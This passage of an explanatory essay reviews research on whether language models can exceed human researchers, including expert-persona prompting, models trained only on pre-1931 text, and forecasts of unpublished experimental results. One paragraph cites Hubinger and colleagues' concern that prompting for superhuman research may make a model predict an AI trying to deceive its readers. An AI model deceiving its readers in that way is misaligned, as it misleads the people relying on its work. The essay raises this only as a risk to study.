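Asking for too much can make the program do worse than the people it learned from. In another of the paper's examples, one action always scores slightly below 1, say 0.9, and a second action scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The people in the records choose each action equally often, so they average 0.5. Every attempt that scored 1 used the second action, so a program asked for a score of 1 will always choose that action and will average 0.1. Similarly, a prompt for the most spectacular finding ever published might produce a small, noisy study, because such studies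 produce many of the spectacular findings.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the requested score is at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the chance that an action has an unexpected result, α is the share of recorded attempts that reached the requested score, and *H* is the number of steps in the task. If actions always have the same result and the records include the best possible score, a program with unlimited records can match that score. Mathematics comes close to meeting the condition on results, since a valid proof doesn't become invalid on the next attempt. Experiments usually don't. And if nobody in the records reached the requested score, α is zero and the theorem promises nothing.

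The method can fail when the number of records is limited, even if no luck is involved. In one test, the program had to steer a point across a plane to a goal in the centre. It scored +1 for each step inside the goal and −1 for each step in a surrounding "ring of fire". The records came from random walks that drifted towards the top right. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any finished with a positive score. Programs that learned from these records and were then asked for high scores also failed to get a positive score. They did well when the researchers changed the scoring so that it rose gradually towards the goal, because then even poor walks showed which direction was better.

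The researchers also show that, in general, the method can't join the good part of one attempt to the good part of another. Older methods of reinforcement learning can, because they estimate the value of each step separately. This matters because the imagined researcher would probably combine one scientist's skill at choosing questions with another's care in the lab. But the programs they studied were small and steered simulated bodies. Abreu and colleagues found that language models can, to some extent, combine what different people know, and a description in words gives them much more information than a single number does.

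### Expert personas and assistants

A good prompt for a base model had to make it likely that the author of the text would answer well. Most people now use assistants, which have also been through post-training. Hubinger and colleagues think this training may be a lasting form of conditioning, or may turn the model into something no longer well described as a predictor. Either way, "You are an expert" now works mainly as an instruction, and it adds little if the assistant already gives the best answer it can.

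*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles, such as lawyer and mother, on nine models trained to follow instructions. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions in 26 subjects. No role led to significantly better answers than giving the model no role, and some made the answers worse. Roles that fitted the subject did only about 0.4 percentage points better than roles that didn't.

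Accuracy rose considerably when Zheng and colleagues chose the best role for each question after seeing the answers. Chance could produce such a rise even if no role helped the model use hidden knowledge. Suppose that each change of role reshuffles the model's answer at random, with a 5 per cent chance of giving the right one. With 162 roles, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.9 per cent. Most of the methods they tried for choosing the role in advance did little better than picking one at random.

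*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports a somewhat more favourable result for nine models on 27 sets of questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 per cent of the sets, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37 per cent of the sets when it played an expert in the right branch of the subject. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered some scores by almost 30 percentage points.

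They also varied the persona's education from none to graduate level and its expertise from broad to narrow. These tests are closer to Sutskever's proposal, because a model can extrapolate to greater ability only if its answers improve as the described ability increases. Performance sometimes rose with education and specialisation, but the effects were often inconsistent or negligible.

A persona can make answers look more expert while making them less accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that a short expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 71.6 to 68.0 per cent, and a long one to 66.3. On open-ended tasks, expert personas improved an AI judge's scores for writing and science but lowered them for coding. One model correctly calculated a 35/36 probability that two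 dice add up to at least three, but got the problem wrong when told to be a mathematics expert.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens the habits of style and format that models learn in post-training, but makes them worse at recalling facts. They also found that a persona from any field improved the reasoning, coding and science scores of models trained on another model's written reasoning, perhaps because any longer prompt led these models to reason more. They conclude that a persona can only amplify behaviour that the model learned in earlier training.

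Results elsewhere are mixed, as *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) points out, and some studies report that role prompts improve reasoning. None of the three persona experiments asked for a researcher better than any alive, and most of their questions had answers that were already known. The experiments are evidence that naming an expert doesn't reliably bring out more knowledge from an assistant. We can infer less from them about what a base model would write given good evidence that the author was a brilliant scientist.

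### Bringing out an ability and creating one

A prompt changes which text is most likely, but not the model's parameters. Suppose the list of prime factors from Yudkowsky's essay carried the heading "Every entry checked by computer". An exact predictor would then always give the true factors, while a model that can't factor would write wrong numbers that look like entries in a checked list. Similarly, even if a prompt made a model assign probability 1 to the next paper solving the alignment problem, the model would still have to find the solution to write the paper.

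Hubinger and colleagues propose finding this limit by running a series of prompts that describe better and better work, and stopping when the results no longer improve. Beyond that point, either the model lacks the abilities needed or prompts of this kind can't bring them out. Someone must be able to judge the results, which is easier for proofs than for theories of plant growth.

Extrapolation could still give the imagined researcher some advantages over real ones. Suppose that 40 per cent of students, 70 per cent of recent graduates and 90 per cent of professors check whether a difference in height could be due to chance. A model that has learned this trend can plausibly continue it to a researcher who always checks. But if no student, graduate or professor has thought of a new explanation of plant growth, the rate is zero in every group, and continuing the trend gives zero again. The model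 can most easily extrapolate reliability, which sampling at a low temperature can also improve.

If the model can write out its reasoning, greater reliability may also lead to new results, as in the example of the 20-step proof. Hubinger and colleagues note that asking for step-by-step reasoning helps a predictor because it makes the predicted author more likely to be a careful one and divides a hard prediction into easier ones. The extra steps also give the model more computation, which a description of the author can't do. Reinforcement learning can also bring out such reasoning.

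Researchers could test the extrapolation itself on chess. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on games by weak players without including the players' ratings. Researchers could train a model on games labeled with ratings, none above 1500, then prompt it for a game between players rated 2000 and measure how well it played at an ordinary temperature. A rating of 1700 would mean it had extrapolated beyond every player in its data. Researchers could then check whether it only made fewer blunders or also found plans the weaker players never used.

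The author whose research a model predicts may also not be human. Hubinger and colleagues observe that an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by exceptional people in 1990, but almost certainly by a program in 2022. As AI systems improve, a model asked for superhuman research will increasingly predict what an AI would write. They consider this dangerous because that AI might be trying to deceive its readers, and they recommend asking only for work that people could do. They set the limit at what a group of very capable people could do under perfect conditions in about five years, which would still include a great deal of research that nobody has done.

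## Models trained only on old text and asked for later discoveries

Researchers can test whether a model can go beyond the people it learned from by training it only on text up to a chosen year and asking it for a later discovery. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a test of this kind at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a language model on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it found general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. According to Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), a newspaper article based on Philip Ball's feature in Nature, Hassabis thinks this could test for general AI.

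Today's models were trained on many accounts of relativity, so a model that seems to derive the theory may only be repeating it. Telling the model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't solve this. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly linked to the question. The model might avoid the word "spacetime" but still focus on the orbit of Mercury, because it was trained on text saying that the orbit turned out to matter.

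A vintage language model is one trained only on text from before a chosen year. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) credits the term to Owain Evans. If no later text has entered its training data, such a model can reach a later discovery only by working it out or by luck. General relativity suits the test because Einstein needed hardly any new measurements to find it, so a model's failure could not be blamed on missing experiments, unlike a failure in the greenhouse trials.

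### Asking a model from before 1900 for modern physics

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried a test of this kind in April 2026 with a 3.3-billion-parameter model called Machina Mirabilis. He trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900, then trained it further on physics texts. He then gave it descriptions of landmark experiments to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics or at special or general relativity.

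One prompt described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Zhang Jiaxin reports that the model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This resembles Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets, or quanta. But most of the model's attempts failed. It wrote plausible language about physics that seemed to imitate its old texts without connecting the phenomena to one another.

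It is hard to say how much credit the pulses deserve. Isaac Newton had thought that light consisted of particles, so the idea was available in old books. Einstein's proposal was more specific. The energy of each packet is proportional to the frequency of the light, ν, so an electron leaves the metal with an energy of at most

E = hν − W

where *h* is a constant and *W* is the energy the electron needs to escape. Brighter light of the same color therefore frees more electrons, but not faster ones. An answer from which a reader could derive this prediction would count as a rediscovery. A remark about pulses leaves nearly all of the work undone.

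Hla's prompts also helped the model. By asking about the photoelectric effect, Hla told it which puzzle in nineteenth-century physics to pursue. The most puzzling fact about the effect, that brighter light doesn't give the electrons more energy, comes from measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902, so any prompt that mentions it gives the model a result from after its cutoff. Hla also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which is a much bigger hint because Einstein built general relativity on it.

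Even so, this model's failure to make a later discovery such as quantum mechanics tells us little, because its base version, GPT-1900, does poorly at school science. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-1900 on multiple-choice questions from school science exams. It got 36.7 per cent of the easier set right, when guessing among four answers would give 25 per cent.

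### A larger model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a larger model, Talkie, in the same month. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose that cutoff because works published before it are in the public domain in the United States.

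One test measured how poorly the model predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. The measure was the model's loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, which is roughly its number of characters. This rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This shows that the cutoff had an effect, but it is a poor measure of foresight. The model may assign a low probability to a description of a rocket launch because the launch was unlikely given its training text, or because the description uses vocabulary that is new to it. Measuring foresight would require comparing the probabilities of descriptions that differ only in the outcome, such as which side won a war.

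A second test asked talkie and smaller vintage models to write programs in Python, a language that appeared about sixty years after their training text ends. Each prompt included a few working programs as examples, and a problem counted as solved if a model got it right at least once in 100 tries. This standard is generous, since a model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has a 63 per cent chance of being counted as solving the problem.

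The models trained only on old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on web pages, which include code. They improved slowly and steadily with scale, but every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the best case, the prompt contained a program that disguises a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the program that recovers the message. It did this by copying the first program and changing a plus sign to a minus.

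Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It applied an old idea in a notation that could not have appeared in its training text. But the prompt supplied the notation and almost the whole answer, so the remaining step was very small compared with a scientific discovery.

To see how much the old text limits talkie, the team trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web pages, using the same amount of computation. The twin did better on average. About half of its advantage disappeared when the team removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. The rest of the gap is difficult to interpret because the twin's training text also covered different subjects and was cleaner. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a vintage model only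 in its cutoff.

Old text comes from scanned pages, and the scans are poor. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues found that training a model on text from conventional scanning software gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same works with the same computation. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. Conventional software handles only the simplest layouts well, so it probably introduces more errors into physics papers, which contain equations and tables, than into novels. Newer scanning software, built on AI models, is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

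Talkie is also surprisingly poor at answering questions about its own period. This matters because Einstein had to know the physics of his day before he could find what was wrong with it. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie's base model was the best at giving high probabilities to authentic answers from the time. But when models had to write their own answers, talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions, against 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern Google model.

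### Later facts in old text

Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and list some of the laws he signed, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. Its answers also refer to the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Misdated modern documents can get into the training text, and so can old books with recent introductions or footnotes. The team's filter searched for telltale phrases but missed some of them.

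Luo and colleagues describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained it on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, going through the text about two and a half times. Keeping later information out was a central concern, so they removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from the text. They then checked the model in two ways for knowledge from after 1913.

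The first check resembled talkie's surprise test and used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The vintage models' surprise began to rise around their cutoffs, while the modern Llama 3.1's stayed nearly flat. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this can't rule out leaks, since text about a few later events could have entered a model's training data without lowering its surprise at most of the others.

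In the second check, they described 1,744 of the events and asked each model what had happened and in which year. A modern model marked the answers. An answer passed only if it gave the right year and a true detail that wasn't in the question. In the table, the science scores are for the base models, and the other scores are for versions trained to answer questions.

| Model | Parameters, billions | Text ends | Easier school science, % correct | Earlier events recalled, % | Later events recalled, % |
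|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 | 1900 | 36.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 | 1913 | 43.3 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| talkie | 13 | 1930 | 55.8 | 34.5 | 0.0 |

The two smaller models could recall only about one in seventeen of the events they were supposed to know, so despite the reassuring figures in the last column, they might have read about many later events without being able to recall them. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, talkie passed on 0.9 per cent of later events (about nine) and TypewriterLM on 0.6 per cent (about seven).

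Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to their sources. The library catalogue sometimes dated every volume of a series by the year the series began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could pass the filter. This is especially risky for a test of scientific discovery, because scientific journals run for decades. A single volume from the 1920s could contain an account of relativity, and questions about events on a timeline might never reveal it.

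Modern knowledge can also enter a model during post-training. Talkie was first trained to answer questions using old etiquette books, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, then rated its answers, and the final stage used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. After this process, an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. GPT-1900 was trained on answers that modern models had written freely, so their understanding of physics could have influenced its answers.

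TypewriterLM's answers came from old documents instead. Except for a short list of common words such as "the" and "this", an answer could use only words from the passage it was based on. On 376 requests that a person from the period could have answered, a modern judge preferred TypewriterLM to GPT-1900 in 46.5 per cent of comparisons. Developers can therefore avoid much of the modern influence with a modest loss in answer quality. Nobody has yet done this with a model capable enough to attempt a discovery.

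### Whether relativity could be derived from text

Some researchers think even a large model trained on perfect text would fail the test. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues this in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper that uses general relativity as its example.

Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its errors couldn't have found relativity by induction, or generalising from data, because there was so little evidence against Newton that it would have had almost no error to reduce. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on. The one known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy adds that the system couldn't have deduced the theory either, because deduction starts from axioms and the necessary ones were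 missing.

On this account, Einstein used abduction, which means inventing an explanation for something puzzling. He imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. If the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same thing, which became known as the equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this conclusion by simulating a physical experience, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of this step because they work only with words.

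Zahavy grants that a model could probably do much of the rest. Given Einstein's physical assumptions, it could plausibly derive the equations of general relativity,

Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖ R = −κ Tᵢₖ

where the left side describes the curvature of spacetime and the right side the matter and energy that cause it. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to these equations by 1913 but dropped them, because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. It took Einstein two more years to recover. Zahavy thinks that current systems could in principle find such a mistake by trying the derivation without one assumption after another.

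Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 would already have read it. Hla's training text ended too early to include the principle, but the elevator prompt supplied it. Neither test therefore requires the model to come up with the principle, the step that Zahavy considers impossible. The 1911 test would still be hard, since Einstein realised only in 1912 that he needed the mathematics of curved surfaces. To test the step Zahavy describes, researchers would have to end the training text before 1907 and leave the elevator out of the prompt.

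The argument about missing data works well against a program that fits formulas to measurements. It is weaker against a language model, which learns from what people wrote about the measurements, including why they disliked theories that fitted them. Zahavy says Einstein was driven by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the newer theory of electricity and magnetism, which works through fields. He accepts that a model searching the literature could find that the newer theory clashed with Newton's idea of time, and he counts proposing a similar field theory of gravity as deduction. The fact that all objects fall at the same rate had been in books for centuries. Most of the ideas Einstein needed were therefore in the text, and the remaining dispute is whether a model could combine them without having felt what it is like to fall.

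Einstein reported that words played no part in his thinking, but this is evidence about how one person found the theory. Other routes may exist, and Zahavy's paper contains no experiment that rules them out. Some evidence also comes from mathematics, where Zahavy thinks discovery needs jumps too. In May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Zhang Jiaxin, Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the study of planetary orbits, called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions. Mullainathan added that the system still combined ideas from the existing literature, and he doubts that models can yet infer universal laws from sparse data.

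A more serious difficulty for a pure predictor is that the physicists of the time mostly wrote the wrong thing. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign of the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept believing in the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shorten by just enough to hide the effect. A model that matched the text of 1900 would usually continue an account of the experiment with an explanation like this that kept the ether, and at a low temperature it would do so nearly every time.

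Researchers today could pick a good continuation out of thousands because they already know the later discovery. A physicist in 1911 given 10,000 proposals, one of them correct, would have had to find it by calculating what each implied, for instance about the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century. A fair test would rank a model's proposals using only the evidence and methods available before the model's training cutoff.

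### Tests with larger models

There may not be enough old text to train a vintage model as capable as the best modern ones, unless developers find ways for models to learn more from each page. The makers of talkie, a vintage model, estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model that matches GPT-3.5. That is about a sixth of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a vintage model at the level of GPT-3 that summer. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest vintage models.

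A failure to find relativity would therefore remain weak evidence for some time. It would mean more as part of a series of tests that started with easier discoveries. Levine and colleagues suggest a 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and a 1942 patent for the process behind photocopiers. If larger models made the easier discoveries but no progress on any that needed a new principle, that would support Zahavy's position. Failure on every test could just as well be due to bad scans or too little physics in the training text. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text, although its books also cover science.

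A success would be stronger evidence, but only if the researchers could rule out help. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter design. Developers would first submit their system and its training procedure. A committee of experts would then choose a historical breakthrough the developers hadn't seen in advance, and supply a dataset with everything known before it and nothing from after. This would stop developers from writing prompts like the elevator one, which lead the model to an answer they already know. The committee could still give away a good deal of the answer when describing the problem, and it would need much better filters than anyone has built to keep later text out of the dataset.

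If a base model passed several such tests, it would show that the text written before a discovery can contain enough information to reach it, and that training a model to predict text can be enough for it to make the discovery. This would be the best evidence yet that a model that can predict research can also do it. The result would apply mainly to discoveries like relativity, where the necessary facts had already been published, and not to those that began with a new observation, such as Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895.

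## Whether models can predict the results of unpublished studies

Forecasting a study's outcome is easier than the task of a vintage model, which has to make a discovery itself, because someone else has already chosen the study's question and method. A model that perfectly predicted the text of results sections would get every outcome right. Current models are far from that, though in several fields they forecast outcomes about as well as experts or better.

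### Laboratory experiments

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on 116 sets of laboratory experiments, 100 from papers that came out in 2025 and 2026 and 16 from unpublished work. The models worked as agents that could search the web, write programs and run simulations for up to eight hours, but they were not allowed to use the source papers. For each set, an agent read a description of the experiments and ranked them by predicted outcome. One set contained 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differed only in an additive, and the agent had to rank them by how much product they yielded.

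The score for a group of *n* experiments is a rank correlation,

score = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the predicted and the true rank of experiment *i*. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. Suppose five greenhouse treatments produce plants of increasing height in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a forecaster predicts C, A, D, B, E. The squared differences add up to 10, so the score is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. The forecaster has put seven of the ten possible pairs in the right order.

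Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average on the published sets, 0.478, but its provider's safety filter blocked 56 of the 100 sets as biological risks. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431. A setting that made it work nearly five times as long didn't raise its score. These averages don't show how well models would forecast typical experiments, because the researchers left out experiments whose results simply rose or fell with one condition, and chose most of the sets partly by how well GPT-6 Astra did in trial runs.

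No model's scores influenced the choice of the 16 unpublished sets, and no model could have read their results. Twelve of the 13 combinations of model and settings ranked the items in these sets better than chance. The scores varied greatly with what the experimenters had measured. Every score was between 0.89 and 0.95 when the agents ranked battery electrolytes by how well they conduct. Scores for ranking electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they withstand ran from −0.55 to 0.07, no better than guessing.

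Models do worse at stating a result than at ranking experiments. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Fifteen models, the newest from around the end of 2025, answered between 14 and 26 per cent correctly without web access. Experts in the relevant subfields answered about 20 per cent correctly. Since 40 per cent of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, guessing on those and getting the rest wrong would give an overall score of 10 to 13 per cent.

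### Machine-learning experiments

Computer experiments are easier to run in large numbers. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as recognising toxic comments. Half the changes were meant to raise the program's score and half to lower it. Five models then predicted the new score from the program, its original score and the proposed change. The table covers 269 changes. R² is the share of the variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, and the slope is how much the prediction rose for each unit of actual change.

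| Model | R² | Slope | Direction right, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes. But a forecaster who can't tell which changes will have large effects should make cautious predictions. If each prediction equals the true average outcome given what the forecaster knows, the slope equals R². All five slopes are higher than R², so by this standard the predictions were slightly too bold.

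The mixture of changes probably made the task easier than real research. A model could correctly predict whether many changes would help or hurt by recognising which ones were meant to be harmful. Researchers normally choose among ideas that are all meant to help, and the effects of those ideas differ less.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could pick the better of two rival ideas from real papers. They trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known outcomes and connected it to a program that searched older papers. It then picked the better idea in 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the further training it scored 51.9 per cent, which the researchers treated as guessing. But they asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing at random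 each time would score only 25 per cent under this rule, so the model may have had some ability even without the further training.

Twenty-five researchers, five for each topic, also judged 45 of the pairs. Their majority votes were right on 22 pairs, and the trained system was right on 29. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, the system was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training can match or beat much larger ones.

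### Neuroscience and social science

The models in these tests had all been through post-training. An earlier test, BrainBench, is better evidence about text prediction itself. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and had neuroscientists change the results, for instance by turning a decrease into an increase, while keeping the background and methods the same. People had to say which version was real. The researchers counted the version with the lower average loss as a model's choice.

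On average, the models were right 81.4 per cent of the time and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4 per cent. Answers from the neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on the topic were right 66.2 per cent of the time. Base models did better than versions trained for conversation, so post-training can't explain the result.

The team also checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts. A model's loss on memorised text, such as the Gettysburg Address, is much lower than the text's complexity would suggest, but the abstracts showed no sign of this. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier abstracts had had more time to get into training data. In the most convincing check, the team trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience articles, excluding the test items, and it also beat the experts.

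This success rate is still far from foresight. A forecaster who was right at this rate and gave each chosen answer a probability of 81.4 per cent would have an average loss of 0.69 bits, compared with 1 bit for tossing a coin. The task is also easier than an ordinary forecast, because the forecaster only has to choose between two versions, one of which is correct.

Models have come closest to real results in survey experiments, where researchers show people different messages and compare their answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, working paper, 2024) covers 70 such experiments, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 was asked to answer as a representative sample of Americans would. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasts. In *Can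 large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts for one large study had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026), the later version of the working paper, found that GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies that weren't public when its training text ended. The correlations were lower for 15 very large experiments, but pooled expert forecasts did no better on those. According to Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice their real size. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the correlation, so a forecaster can rank messages well and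 still badly misjudge the size of their effects. Success at predicting these results is also less surprising than success in chemistry, since much of what people write expresses their opinions and reactions.

### Where the accuracy comes from

A forecaster can often be right just by knowing what usually happens, for instance by always predicting "taller" for the greenhouse trials, so researchers need to compare models with such simple rules. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date, including versions of those advances with altered details. No model got more than 52.6 per cent right, while always answering "no" would have got 57 per cent right. GPT-5.4 rejected one real finding about opioids partly on the grounds that such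 a specific finding was unlikely to appear in time.

GPT-5.4 did far better at choosing which of several approaches would lead to an advance, scoring 79.2 per cent. The two results are compatible because whether an advance appears by December depends partly on who is working on it, which a model can't infer from knowledge of nature.

A study's description can also contain clues to its result. Wen and colleagues tested 289 features of research ideas, such as how complex or specialised they were. Their system was right 81.3 per cent of the time on average when the feature was stronger in the winning idea, and 68.5 per cent when it wasn't. It may have relied partly on such features, though they can't account for all its success. On BrainBench, models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they must have used the background and methods. But researchers write the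 background after they know the outcome, and they tend to introduce the ideas that their results support. Tu and colleagues removed most clues of this kind by describing all the experiments in a set with the same neutral template.

Knowledge of earlier studies helps too. Sehwag and colleagues found that background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points, but background the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. Further training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles raised one model's BrainBench score by 3 per cent. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did well on BrainBench, so a model may use such knowledge without following a paper's argument in the usual order.

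There is less evidence that models base their forecasts on an accurate understanding of what causes the results. Tu and colleagues studied groups of experiments that differed in a numerical variable such as temperature or concentration. The agents ranked the experiments in strict or nearly strict order of that variable in a quarter of the groups, but the real results followed such an order in only 11 per cent. The agents also calculated quantities that were easy to compute, such as a molecule's energy, without testing whether these determined the outcome.

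Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, tested whether causal explanations improve forecasts. A model explained in writing why a planned change to a machine-learning program should affect its performance, and the researchers compared forecasts made with and without this explanation. In 72 experiments with programs that predict the effects of chemicals in biological assays, the average error was 0.0204 with the explanation and 0.0206 without it. Repeated forecasts agreed much more closely when the model had the explanation, but they were not noticeably more accurate.

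In a separate check, an explanation the researchers wrote lowered the forecaster's error by 2.6 percentage points. The forecaster could therefore use a correct mechanism when given one. The models' own explanations may have been wrong, or may only have repeated what the forecaster was already using.

### Surprising results

Research often advances most when a result is unexpected, so accuracy on ordinary results could be misleading. A more useful test is whether models can predict results that surprise experts. The test can't be based on results to which the model itself gives a low probability, because no forecaster can do well on those. If a forecaster correctly gives 100 treatments a 90 per cent chance of working, about ten will fail, and it will have predicted success for all ten.

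The evidence is mixed. In *SciPredict*, models were less accurate on questions that experts thought nobody could answer without running the experiment. *Can AI replace human subjects?*, which used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 154 psychology experiments, shows a similar pattern. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. Interactions are usually harder to guess from common sense.

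On BrainBench, though, people and models mostly found different abstracts hard. The average correlation in difficulty was 0.15 between people and models, compared with 0.75 between models. Models were therefore right about many results that neuroscientists got wrong. Some of this may come from clues that people overlooked, but some may come from patterns across more papers than anyone could read.

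Asking several models gives little protection against surprises. In the laboratory tests, the agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. The combined rankings were somewhat better than the average agent's, but voting doesn't remove errors that the agents share, as was also true of the chess players' moves.

### Choosing which experiment to run

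Even an unreliable forecast helps someone who has more ideas than time to test them. Bansal and colleagues give a formula for how much it helps. If forecasts and outcomes both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, the idea with the highest forecast will on average achieve *r* times the best idea's gain over the average idea. Since *r* is the square root of R², choosing by Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts would achieve about 70 per cent of that gain, and choosing by Kimi K3's about 36 per cent.

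With ten ideas, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. Running only the idea Opus ranks highest would gain about 1.08 standard deviations. Someone without forecasts would have to run four or five of the ideas and keep the best one to do as well. The forecasts would save a lot of time when an experiment takes a season in a greenhouse, even if the formula somewhat overestimates the gain for ideas that are all meant to help.

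A researcher who wants to learn something, rather than find the best treatment, may need to choose a different experiment. An experiment whose outcome is 99 per cent certain provides 0.08 bits of information on average, while one with even odds provides a full bit. To find the informative experiments, the researcher needs to know how far to trust each forecast. The experts in *SciPredict* could judge this well. They were right about 5 per cent of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and 80 per cent on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time, regardless of their stated confidence.

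On BrainBench, by contrast, models were right more often when the two versions of an abstract differed more in loss. The questions and models were different, but researchers may do better to read a model's probabilities directly than to ask how sure it is. The developers of many leading models don't give access to those probabilities.

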